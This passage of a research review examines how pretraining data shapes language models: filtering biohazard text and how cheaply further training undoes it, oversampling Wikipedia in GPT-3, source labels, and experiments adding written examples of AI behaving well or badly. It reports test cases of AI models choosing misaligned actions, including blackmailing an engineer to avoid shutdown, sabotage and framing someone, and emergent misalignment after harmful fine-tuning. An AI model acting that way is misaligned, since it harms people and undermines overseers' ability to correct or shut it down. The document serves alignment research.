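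Better suppression can still be reversed. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance at every model size by training the models further on the removed proteins. This cost more for larger models, but less than $80 even for the largest. Most of the relevant protein data is public, which removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

Filtering's advantage over post-training safeguards also depends on the test. Compared with a leading method of removing knowledge after pretraining, document filtering took only 1.5 times as much further training to undo in Rathi and Radford's largest model, and replacing tokens took 13 times as much. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, so the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not hold for other measures or safeguards.

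In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on the filtered corpus and interleaved steps that reversed the training objective on medical text, much as Coalson and colleagues did with toxic text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to make this model match an unfiltered one as to do the same with a model trained with filtering alone.

None of these experiments used models larger than 7 billion parameters, and current open models can have hundreds of billions or more. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. The study of factual relations by Merullo and colleagues gives this concern some support, since a model with 7 billion parameters needed only about a quarter as many examples as one with 1 billion. A filter that leaves 2% of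 the dangerous text in a corpus might therefore leave enough for a very large model to learn from, even if that is too little for a small one.

### What happens to neighbouring science

Vaccine research and weapons research overlap, so a filter that removes enough to be useful may also remove knowledge that doctors and biologists need. A narrow filter leaves related facts in articles on neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on Wikipedia, one that deleted only biology articles and one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

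The results in *Deep Ignorance* are encouraging on this point, but MMLU is a weak test of it because its biology questions are at school and college level. A model could answer them all and still lose what a working virologist would ask about, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. In the protein study, too, "non-viral performance" is an average over many proteins, which could hide losses on some of them. Rathi and Radford found a small decline in biology, which is a reason to expect some loss of knowledge closely related to the filtered material.

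Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's danger. Picking the right option is easier than writing a correct answer, so a filtered model that scores 35% may be less useful to an attacker than its score suggests. In a better experiment, specialists would use filtered and unfiltered models for real laboratory planning, on both harmless and simulated dangerous projects.

Developers can limit the loss in a few ways. O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of the deleted documents with other scientific text that their classifier had approved. The model that combined this replacement text with the word list in the main stage almost matched the unfiltered model on MMLU. A company can also keep two versions, a filtered one for the public and a full one for approved scientists. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so a developer could make the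 full version by training the filtered one on the removed text, without starting again.

Roland and colleagues designed a model that can be used with or without much of its knowledge of sensitive subjects. They added a small module to each layer for each subject. Text on virology always updates the virology modules but updates the shared parameters only about half the time. As a result, the modules hold much of what the model learns about virology, and the developer can switch them off for the public and on for a virologist. With four subjects, one training run produced a good approximation of five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* likewise confined biology to part of a model's parameters and then erased that part. For the same loss of biology knowledge, this did less damage to other subjects than either of the filters the paper tested.

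The modular design also works better than filtering when labels are poor. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training text unlabelled, the filtered models predicted the removed subjects about as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. Modular models with the modules switched off did only about as well as an unfiltered model after 60%. Once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text seems to affect it more than the rest of the model. But no method can cleanly separate two subjects that depend on the same facts, and the researchers have measured only cross-entropy loss, not whether a scientist would find the model useful.

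### Information in the prompt

A model can still use a fact it did not learn in training if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Search tools supply text in the same way, and that text can include misinformation that never went through the training filter.

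A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts. It also made them more resistant to several other attacks. But no combination of defences resisted an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That argument was fair for a chatbot that explains one abstract at a time, but it is less convincing for current models, which can search for and combine dozens of papers and work through a long plan with little help.

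Filtering can still make misuse easier to detect. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the relevant knowledge has to look it up or work it out step by step, which gives a monitoring system more text to inspect. This helps only a company that runs its own model.

### Why a common false belief is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small number of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. This would explain why their results differ so much from those with 4chan posts. Popular misconceptions fall somewhere between the two, because they are factual claims but are short, widespread and about as easy to learn as insults.

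Length matters because dangerous instructions are useful only if many details are right. Suppose that after filtering, a model still recalls any given detail with a probability of 80%. It will repeat a one-sentence misconception 80% of the time. If a procedure depends on ten separate details, the model will get all of them right with a probability of only

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A filter can therefore miss a fair amount of technical text and still help. Misconceptions also appear in jokes, forum arguments and articles that refute them, so a filter for them has to search many more kinds of text.

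The standard for success also depends on the subject. A developer may want a model to answer questions about weapons with nonsense, but nonsense about vaccines is another false answer. In the medical experiment, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtering out a whole subject can therefore increase false output on that subject, which is tolerable only if nobody has a good reason to ask about it.

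As a further safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and mixed the results into the last stage of training, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. It didn't work, and scores on the hazard questions often rose. Slocum and colleagues had made a model adopt a single false claim with thousands of documents that all supported it. The rewritten papers didn't all support one claim, which may be why they failed. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, helped the model guess.

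### What developers disclose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities and especially promising for open-weight models, but warns of its cost and of errors in large datasets. Many developers now report some form of filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among those that had mentioned filtering harmful text before pretraining. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, how they had done it or how they had checked the result. Chen and colleagues described Anthropic's classifiers at some length, but did not give the size of the models or the share of text removed.

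A developer's general claim to filter harmful content can mean very little. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes such a claim about an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, but its detailed description covers only duplicates, adult content and personal data. It gives no amounts and leaves filtering for individual harms to future models.

The Chinese company Moonshot has disclosed more. In October 2026 it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). The company removed cybersecurity data from the pretraining text and from later training exercises, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story. The model scored 81% on an internal test of finding and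 exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% without these measures.

This comparison is rare because it uses a model the size of a leading one and tests practical tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. The effect is small. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the measures slowed the growth in hacking ability but didn't stop it. The test is Moonshot's own. The company also changed two stages of training at once, so the result doesn't show how much pretraining filters contributed.

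Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters. That justification now looks weak for protein models because the missing ability is so easy to restore.

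## Repeating trusted text: Wikipedia and books in GPT-3

Listing sources that are usually right, and giving them more weight in training, is much easier than recognising misinformation in order to remove it. The best-documented early example is GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the size and weight of every source in the model's training text, details that developers of leading commercial models now rarely publish.

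### How often GPT-3 read each source

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens from five sources that together held about 499 billion. The number of passes over a source is

epochs = w × T / S

Here w is the source's weight (the share of training tokens that come from it), T is the total number of training tokens, and S is the size of the source. The table compares each weight with the source's natural share, which is its share of the 499 billion tokens.

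| Source | Tokens (billions) | Natural share | Weight | Weight ÷ natural share | Epochs by the formula | Epochs as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82.2% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

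OpenAI therefore oversampled Wikipedia about fivefold. Rounding can explain the gap between 3.0 and 3.4 epochs, but not the gap in the WebText2 row, where 2.9 epochs would imply a weight of about 18%. One of the published figures is probably wrong.

OpenAI repeated one of its two collections of books and sampled the other as sparsely as Common Crawl. The largest share of the extra weight went to WebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that repetition would cause a little overfitting, in which a model learns the particular training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere, but they accepted this in exchange for better text.

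### Why GPT-3 still repeated misconceptions

Oversampling trusted text did not stop GPT-3 from repeating popular misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Suppose that one Wikipedia article corrects a myth and 1,000 pages in Common Crawl repeat it. At the published rates, GPT-3 would have trained on the correction 3.4 times and the myth 440 times. If OpenAI had sampled every source equally, those figures would have been 0.6 and about 600. Oversampling raised the ratio of corrections to myths almost eightfold, but the myth would still have appeared about 130 times as often.

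A lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they stored. The models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. GPT-3 was 25 times larger, but a fact that appeared once in Wikipedia, and nowhere else, would have come up only three or four times in its training.

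GPT-3's failures are only suggestive evidence against oversampling. Nobody trained a second GPT-3 without oversampling, and that model might have repeated more misconceptions. Comparing GPT-3 with another company's model would not isolate the effect of repetition, because OpenAI also filtered Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, keeping pages that resembled its reference texts. When Longpre and colleagues left Wikipedia out of the Pile, question-answering performance fell by only 0.3%, but they did not test for misconceptions.

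### Training on nothing but Wikipedia

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled test of a more extreme measure. They further pretrained a finished 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia alone, then had it continue a set of factual sentences and compared its output with the relevant Wikipedia articles. They measured the share of names and other specific entities in the output that did not appear in the article, and the share of continuations that a separate model classified as supported by a sentence in the article.

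| Model and further training | Names not in the article | Supported continuations | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, none | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| Wikipedia | 52.5% | 2.8% | 0.85 |
| Wikipedia, title before each sentence | 34.4% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| The same, loss on second half of sentences only | 31.6% | 7.6% | 0.81 |
| 530 billion parameters, none | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 |
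| Title and second-half loss | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.68 |

Adding more Wikipedia text made no difference by itself, but putting the article's title before every sentence helped a lot. Developers cut training text into chunks, so a model may read that "he" served as a senator from Illinois without seeing his name. The title restores the missing subject. Computing the loss only on the second half of each sentence also helped, presumably because a sentence usually names its subject first and states the fact afterwards.

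The fall in wrong names probably overstates the gain in accuracy. A model that has learned to stay close to one article's subject will mention more names from that article, whether or not its statements are true. The share of supported continuations rose much less. With a more cautious way of choosing tokens, it was 10.1% before any further training, 7.1% after training on plain Wikipedia text and 8.7% after training with titles. Adding titles therefore reversed only part of the drop. Wikipedia was both the training text and the standard of truth, so a true statement that the article left out counted as an error.

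The method of choosing tokens mattered more than the extra Wikipedia text. Greedy decoding reduced the untreated small model's share of wrong names from 52.4% to 39.9% without further training, but the output often got stuck in repetition.

Recent attempts to train models for accuracy after pretraining have not done well either. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared five such methods on the same benchmark and found no clear advantage over the base model. One method's final training step corrected 38 answers on *TruthfulQA* but made 42 correct ones wrong.

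### Labelling the source

A title gives the model the topic of a sentence. A source label lets it treat text from an encyclopedia differently from text from a gossip site. Warnings on false documents mostly failed when Slocum and colleagues used them in a short, late stage of training, but labels have worked better in pretraining.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of one part useful biographies to seven parts junk text. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models had stored only a twentieth as much as models given the same exposure without the junk. With 300 exposures they stored a third as much, and even with 1,000 they stored slightly less. When the same special token was put before every useful text, they stored half as much after only 100 exposures. Adding a token can therefore help more than tripling the number of repetitions, and it takes almost no extra training compute.

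In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on real web text. They labelled each page by putting its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top for the first 90% of training. They left the labels off for the last 10% because a model that always trained with them did worse without them. The labelled model, which had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

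It scored 38.5% on *TruthfulQA*, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. This is weak evidence that labels improve truthfulness. Gao and colleagues trained each model once and used no more than 1,000 questions per test, so each score has a margin of error of about three points. The ordinary model also reached 37.8% when given more or better-selected text, so most of the gain may come from more efficient learning in general.

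Labels also let a user choose a source when asking a question. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no label, 53.6% with 4chan's address in the prompt and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made its output much less toxic. The training labels worked even when Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, which suggests that they mainly group pages from the same source, though grouping alone doesn't teach a model which sources are reliable.

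A model can work that out to some extent. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them. Other training texts stated who each alias stood for, and began with one of two random strings. Texts with the first string always agreed with the answers, and texts with the second never did. In a second round, the model saw new statements with both strings but no answers to check them against. It absorbed more from the statements that began with the reliable string. The effect was small, first became noticeable at about a billion parameters, and grew with model size. (On one test, the model absorbed even more from statements with a string it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain.)

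In this experiment, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. An encyclopedia could meet that standard on subjects where most of the web is right, and the model might then give its claims more weight where most of the web is wrong. But if a misconception is common enough, contradicting it would make the encyclopedia seem less reliable. None of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

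Labels can also do some harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, which may matter for chatbots because many questions to them are short. With longer prompts, the models did about as well as those trained without labels.

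### What repetition costs

A few passes over the same text cost very little. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

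D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and the value never exceeds 16 times as much. The formula overestimates the value of extreme repetition. In models trained for 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training.

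Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole training set, whereas oversampling repeats a small part of it. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied that case in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, using models trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were fresh and the other 10% came from repeating a small subset. When the subset was 0.1% of the total and was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did little damage. The researchers suspect that, in between, the model can memorise the subset but only by using up much of its capacity.

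They also ran a version in which repeated text made up 3% of training, the same as Wikipedia's weight in GPT-3. Even at the worst number of repeats, the repetition hurt the models' prediction of ordinary text no more than making them 15% smaller would have. But on a test of copying a paragraph that had already appeared several times in the prompt, they did as badly as models a third of their size. A chatbot that answers from an article it has just retrieved has to copy names and figures correctly.

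It is unclear whether GPT-3 suffered this kind of damage. Larger models are harmed after fewer repeats, and extrapolating that trend suggests that as few as two passes could noticeably damage a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hernandez and colleagues expected the real effect to be milder, since such models train on more than 100 billion tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the penalty for repetition grows faster than the number of repeats, and is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets. GPT-3 is a very large model and an encyclopedia is a small dataset, so both factors suggest a steeper penalty, although that study also repeated whole datasets.

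Memorisation also makes test scores unreliable. Brown and colleagues dropped four language-modelling benchmarks made from Wikipedia because all of their text was in GPT-3's training data. A model that has memorised an article will look accurate on questions worded like the article, but may still give the popular wrong answer when someone asks in everyday language.

Heavy repetition of one source could also narrow the range of styles a model associates with true statements. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models a prompt containing obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked them to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges by how a claim sounds will do badly on this test. Performance swung back and forth during pretraining instead of improving steadily. More text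 in an encyclopedia's even tone might encourage a model to judge by tone, but this is speculation.

### When repetition beats adding weaker text

Developers who run out of good text can repeat it or add worse text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They filtered a large web corpus down to the tenth that a quality classifier rated highest. Ten passes over that tenth produced better models than one pass over the whole corpus, as long as the researchers increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation.

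A model with 12.6 billion parameters averaged 0.550 on 22 tests after one pass over a large enough supply of the best text. With the same total amount of training, but ten passes over a tenth as much text, it scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. Repetition still lowered the score, but by less than using the weaker text did. Fang and colleagues expect the advantage of repeating the best text to disappear when good text is much scarcer than compute. A couple of passes over the larger corpus would then probably work better.

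They also tried repeating individual documents. When they had far more good text than they needed, using the top-rated documents once each worked best. When good text was scarcer, it worked slightly better to show the model the best documents up to five times and weaker ones less often. This supports the basic idea of oversampling, that repeating an excellent document can help more than adding a poor one. However, the 22 tests cover reading, reasoning and general knowledge, and a model could improve on all of them while still repeating the same misconceptions.

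### Saving curated text for the end

Developers no longer weight Wikipedia as OpenAI did because training sets have grown much faster than Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage. The institute's copy of Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks has 3.69 billion tokens, so by the epoch formula, a weight of 3% would require about 48 passes.

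Instead, the two sources made up 0.04% of the mixture, close to their natural share, and the model trained on about two thirds of their text once. DeepMind had already repeated Wikipedia less than OpenAI did when it trained its 2021 model Gopher. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), it set Wikipedia's weight at 2% so that Gopher would train on all of it once.

Olmo 3's developers did repeat other text, training the model on mathematical web pages about four and a half times and on computer code three times. To choose how much of each category to use, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture that would give the best scores on a set of benchmarks, with a limit of roughly four to seven passes over any category. A mixture chosen this way favours truthfulness only to the extent that truthfulness raises those scores.

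Many developers now save small, valuable sources for a later stage of pretraining, often called midtraining. The largest late-stage mixture in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), with 300 billion tokens, repeated its Wikipedia text four times. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, misinformation that came last had a strong effect, so accurate text that comes last might too.

In the one direct comparison here, saving higher-quality text for the end of training brought no benefit. Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, of which 10% or 20% was higher-quality text. With a 20% share, the average score was 41.6 whether that text came at the end or was spread throughout. With 10%, it was 41.0 at the end and 41.3 spread throughout. MMLU scores also hardly differed, but they were too close to guessing to be very informative. The researchers think late placement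 may help more with smaller amounts of text or with specialised subjects such as mathematics. Late placement also lets a developer add good text that was not ready when training began.

### Who decides what to trust

WebText2, the dataset that got the most extra weight in GPT-3's training mixture, consists of pages chosen by anonymous Reddit users. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes it as pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Users can upvote a page because it is funny or agreeable, without checking whether it is true. WebText2 had about seven times Wikipedia's weight in the mixture, so most of the text repeated in GPT-3's training was popular on a forum, not written or edited as reference material.

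Newer quality classifiers favor a different kind of popular text. *Olmo 3* describes a classifier trained to prefer text that resembles chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Fang and colleagues picked the best tenth of their data with a classifier trained on similar examples. Such classifiers reward clear, helpful explanations, which can still be wrong.

Wikipedia's editors check claims against published sources, which makes it a better choice for truthfulness. But it covers what publishers and journalists have written about, and contains little about how a side effect feels, how people in one town speak, or what to do when a landlord keeps a deposit. Fang and colleagues warn that repeating or resampling text can amplify biases, and a model trained on heavily repeated Wikipedia text would learn its gaps as well as its facts.

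An encyclopedia also goes out of date. The copy of Wikipedia in Olmo 3's training text dates from March 2023, while the web pages run to the end of 2024. Oversampling Wikipedia would have given extra weight to old information about anything that changed in between, such as who holds an office. It would also have given extra weight to Wikipedia's mistakes.

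## Adding written examples of good AI behaviour

OpenAI both added good text and removed bad text when training GPT-3, so GPT-3 can't show whether one works better than the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two measures directly, using one model design and one web corpus. It covers misaligned behaviour instead of false statements. The web contains a lot of fiction and commentary in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. The researchers asked whether a model trained on such text is more likely to choose those actions when told that it is an AI.

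Their version of oversampling used newly written documents, not repeats of existing ones. The effect on the mixture is the same.

### The corpus, the filter and the added documents

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text. It then went through midtraining on another 50 billion tokens, with longer documents, higher-quality text and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model reused the pretraining that O'Brien and colleagues had done for their biology experiment.

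The filter used a word list to delete any document with a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues designed it to catch all 230 bad portrayals of AI in a hand-labelled sample, and accepted many false alarms. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, including a midtraining news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. They replaced the deleted text by repeating some of what remained. The filtered model was therefore trained on little text about AI, good or bad.

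The added documents were based on the test questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts on AI safety and wrote 2,671 questions about the risks they discussed. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. For each question, other models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents included news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The good examples made up about 1% of one model's training text, and the bad examples made up about 1% of another's.

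Another 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents. Every question offered one aligned and one misaligned action, and the researchers averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of the options.

### Filtering helped, and good examples helped more

The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. "Assistant" refers to the model after post-training, with a prompt describing it as helpful, honest and harmless. The last column is the assistant's average score on seven benchmarks.

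| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Assistant, matched questions | Assistant, held-out questions | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% | 49% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% | 48% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% | 45% |
| Both measures | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% | 47% |
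| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% | 46% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The unfiltered base model therefore had only a slight preference for the aligned action, and the bad examples removed that preference without creating one for misaligned actions. They changed nothing on the held-out questions. The fall from 45% to 9% is much stronger evidence than the rise from 45% to 51% that documents about AI affect a model's answers.

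Filtering and adding good examples combine roughly as the formulas for true and false answers predict. If each multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by a fixed factor, doing both should give 5.3% on the matched questions and 2.6% on the held-out ones. The observed rates were 4.2% and 4.0%. After post-training, though, adding the filter to the good examples brought little further benefit, and when the prompt didn't describe the assistant, it slightly raised the rate of misaligned answers on the matched questions, from 13.2% to 15.6%.

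Tice and colleagues conclude that developers may do better by adding good examples than by trying to remove every bad one. That is probably right for the two methods they tried, but the comparison was uneven. The filter was a crude word list that also deleted neutral and favourable text about AI, while the added documents addressed the test questions one by one. Nobody has yet compared such documents with a filter that removes only bad portrayals of AI.

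Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced unwanted behaviour in a Gemini model, including blackmail in an artificial scenario, to example answers in its post-training data that an earlier model had written. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not. Maini and colleagues likewise got safer models by rewriting harmful pages than by deleting them. When an example is deleted, the model's behaviour in that situation depends on the rest of its training data, which may teach the same behaviour.

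### Expectations about how an AI acts

The proposed mechanism is that a base model predicts the next token, so when a prompt begins "You are an AI", the model continues it as its training text suggests an AI would behave. Tice and colleagues call the resulting distribution over good and bad actions the alignment prior.

Just 1% of the corpus could have so much influence because, as with the false text about one vaccine, the effect depends on the share of the text on that topic. Few ordinary web pages describe an AI deciding whether to copy itself to another server, so several billion tokens of documents about such decisions would outweigh them.

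By the same reasoning, the bad examples should have pushed the score far above 50%, but they did so only when the researchers added them late in training. The next table gives results on the matched questions for examples added throughout training, only in midtraining, or at the end, in an extra billion tokens of which half were examples.

| When the examples came | Good examples, base model | Good examples, assistant | Bad examples, base model | Bad examples, assistant |
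|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 9.4% | 73.5% | 42.6% |

The models given examples throughout had the same midtraining examples as those in the second row, plus ten times as many before that, and yet their base scores moved less. Tice and colleagues can't explain this. They also saw the misaligned score of the model with bad examples throughout drop sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on more of them. Expectations drawn from text are evidently not the whole story, but the late results do show that documents about AI can move a base model's answers in either direction. (The extra stage was more concentrated as well as later, so its larger effect is not purely one of timing.)

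Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide separate support in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave, before training them on example conversations. Two models trained on identical conversations could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents discussed.

### Did the documents simply teach the test?

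The good examples reduced misaligned answers on the held-out questions from 40% to 6%. This is evidence against simple memorisation, which could have explained good results on the matched questions because the documents covered the same situations. The AI's behaviour in the examples must matter, and not only familiarity with the scenarios, because the bad examples covered the same scenarios in the same kinds of document and did not lower the base model's misalignment score.

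The models could still have learned how good answers are worded. All of them practised on multiple-choice questions in midtraining, so knowing the format can't explain the differences between them. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and its answers have a recognisable style. In many of the published samples, the misaligned option ends with an excuse beginning with "since", while the aligned option includes a drawback after "even though" or "even if". The good examples also explained why an AI turned down a tempting alternative, so a model may have learned to favour options that sound like a principled refusal. The researchers could have tested this by rewriting both options in the same neutral style.

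A preference for the first or second option could also distort the comparison, since a model that always picks by position scores 50% across both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest such preference. To account for the whole gap between its 45% and the filtered model's 31%, however, it would have had to ignore the content of about three in four questions and pick the first option about 87% of the time. On most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40 and 60% of the time.

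The test seems to measure more than style. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when acting as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would do. Misalignment scores also rose in models the researchers deliberately made misaligned by other means. On a separate personality test, the base model trained on good examples scored lower for manipulativeness and psychopathy than the unfiltered one. The two models differed little on broader traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences.

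Stories about kind machines worked much less well than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues tried adding public-domain novels, including Huckleberry Finn, rewritten to give them a loyal AI companion, and stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. They suggest that the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the test. Stories also use many tokens on plot and scenery, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be unable to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about its own shutdown. At this size, the benefit extends to new questions of the same kind, but there is little evidence that it extends much further.

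### What post-training left, and what it cost

All the models received the same post-training, on about 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The models trained on the good examples kept their advantage afterwards. They also kept it after further training on ordinary multiple-choice questions and computer code, although such training often weakens safety training.

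But the safety examples in that post-training dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, not with an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers. Post-training that targeted those behaviours might have closed more of the gap. OLMo 2, a finished 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on the added documents, chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the matched questions under the same prompt, slightly less than the 9.3% for the model with good examples. OLMo 2 was also more capable, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a developer can reach a low score without adding such documents to the pretraining text.

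Surprisingly, when the bad examples ran throughout pretraining, the resulting assistant chose fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered one did. Tice and colleagues point to the 4chan result as a possible explanation, since a model that has clearly learned a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When the bad examples were added late, however, the assistant did worse than the unfiltered one. Nobody has measured how much later training is needed for bad examples to help, which a developer would need to know before using them this way.

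The researchers further trained the four main models on subtly harmful medical advice, and separate copies on risky financial advice and on reckless advice about extreme sports. All became broadly misaligned, even on questions unrelated to the advice, and neither the good examples nor the filter protected them consistently. After the financial training, the model with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

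Good examples throughout training lowered the benchmark average by about four points, and late ones by about two. The losses were uneven. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66 to 55% with good examples, but it also fell to 54% with bad examples and stayed at 66% when the researchers combined good examples with the filter. Each result comes from a single training run, which cost about $35,000, so chance may explain much of this. Late examples reduced MMLU from 53 to 47%, although the paper's summary describes MMLU as largely unchanged.

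### Training that carries over to unlike situations

Anthropic has tested larger models on situations less like their training data. In one set of fictional dilemmas, an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's work or frame someone for a crime. Claude models sometimes did such things. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so a model acting as an agent behaved the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to behave in a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

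Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 close copies of the test, in which an assistant declined the bad option, reduced its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1%.

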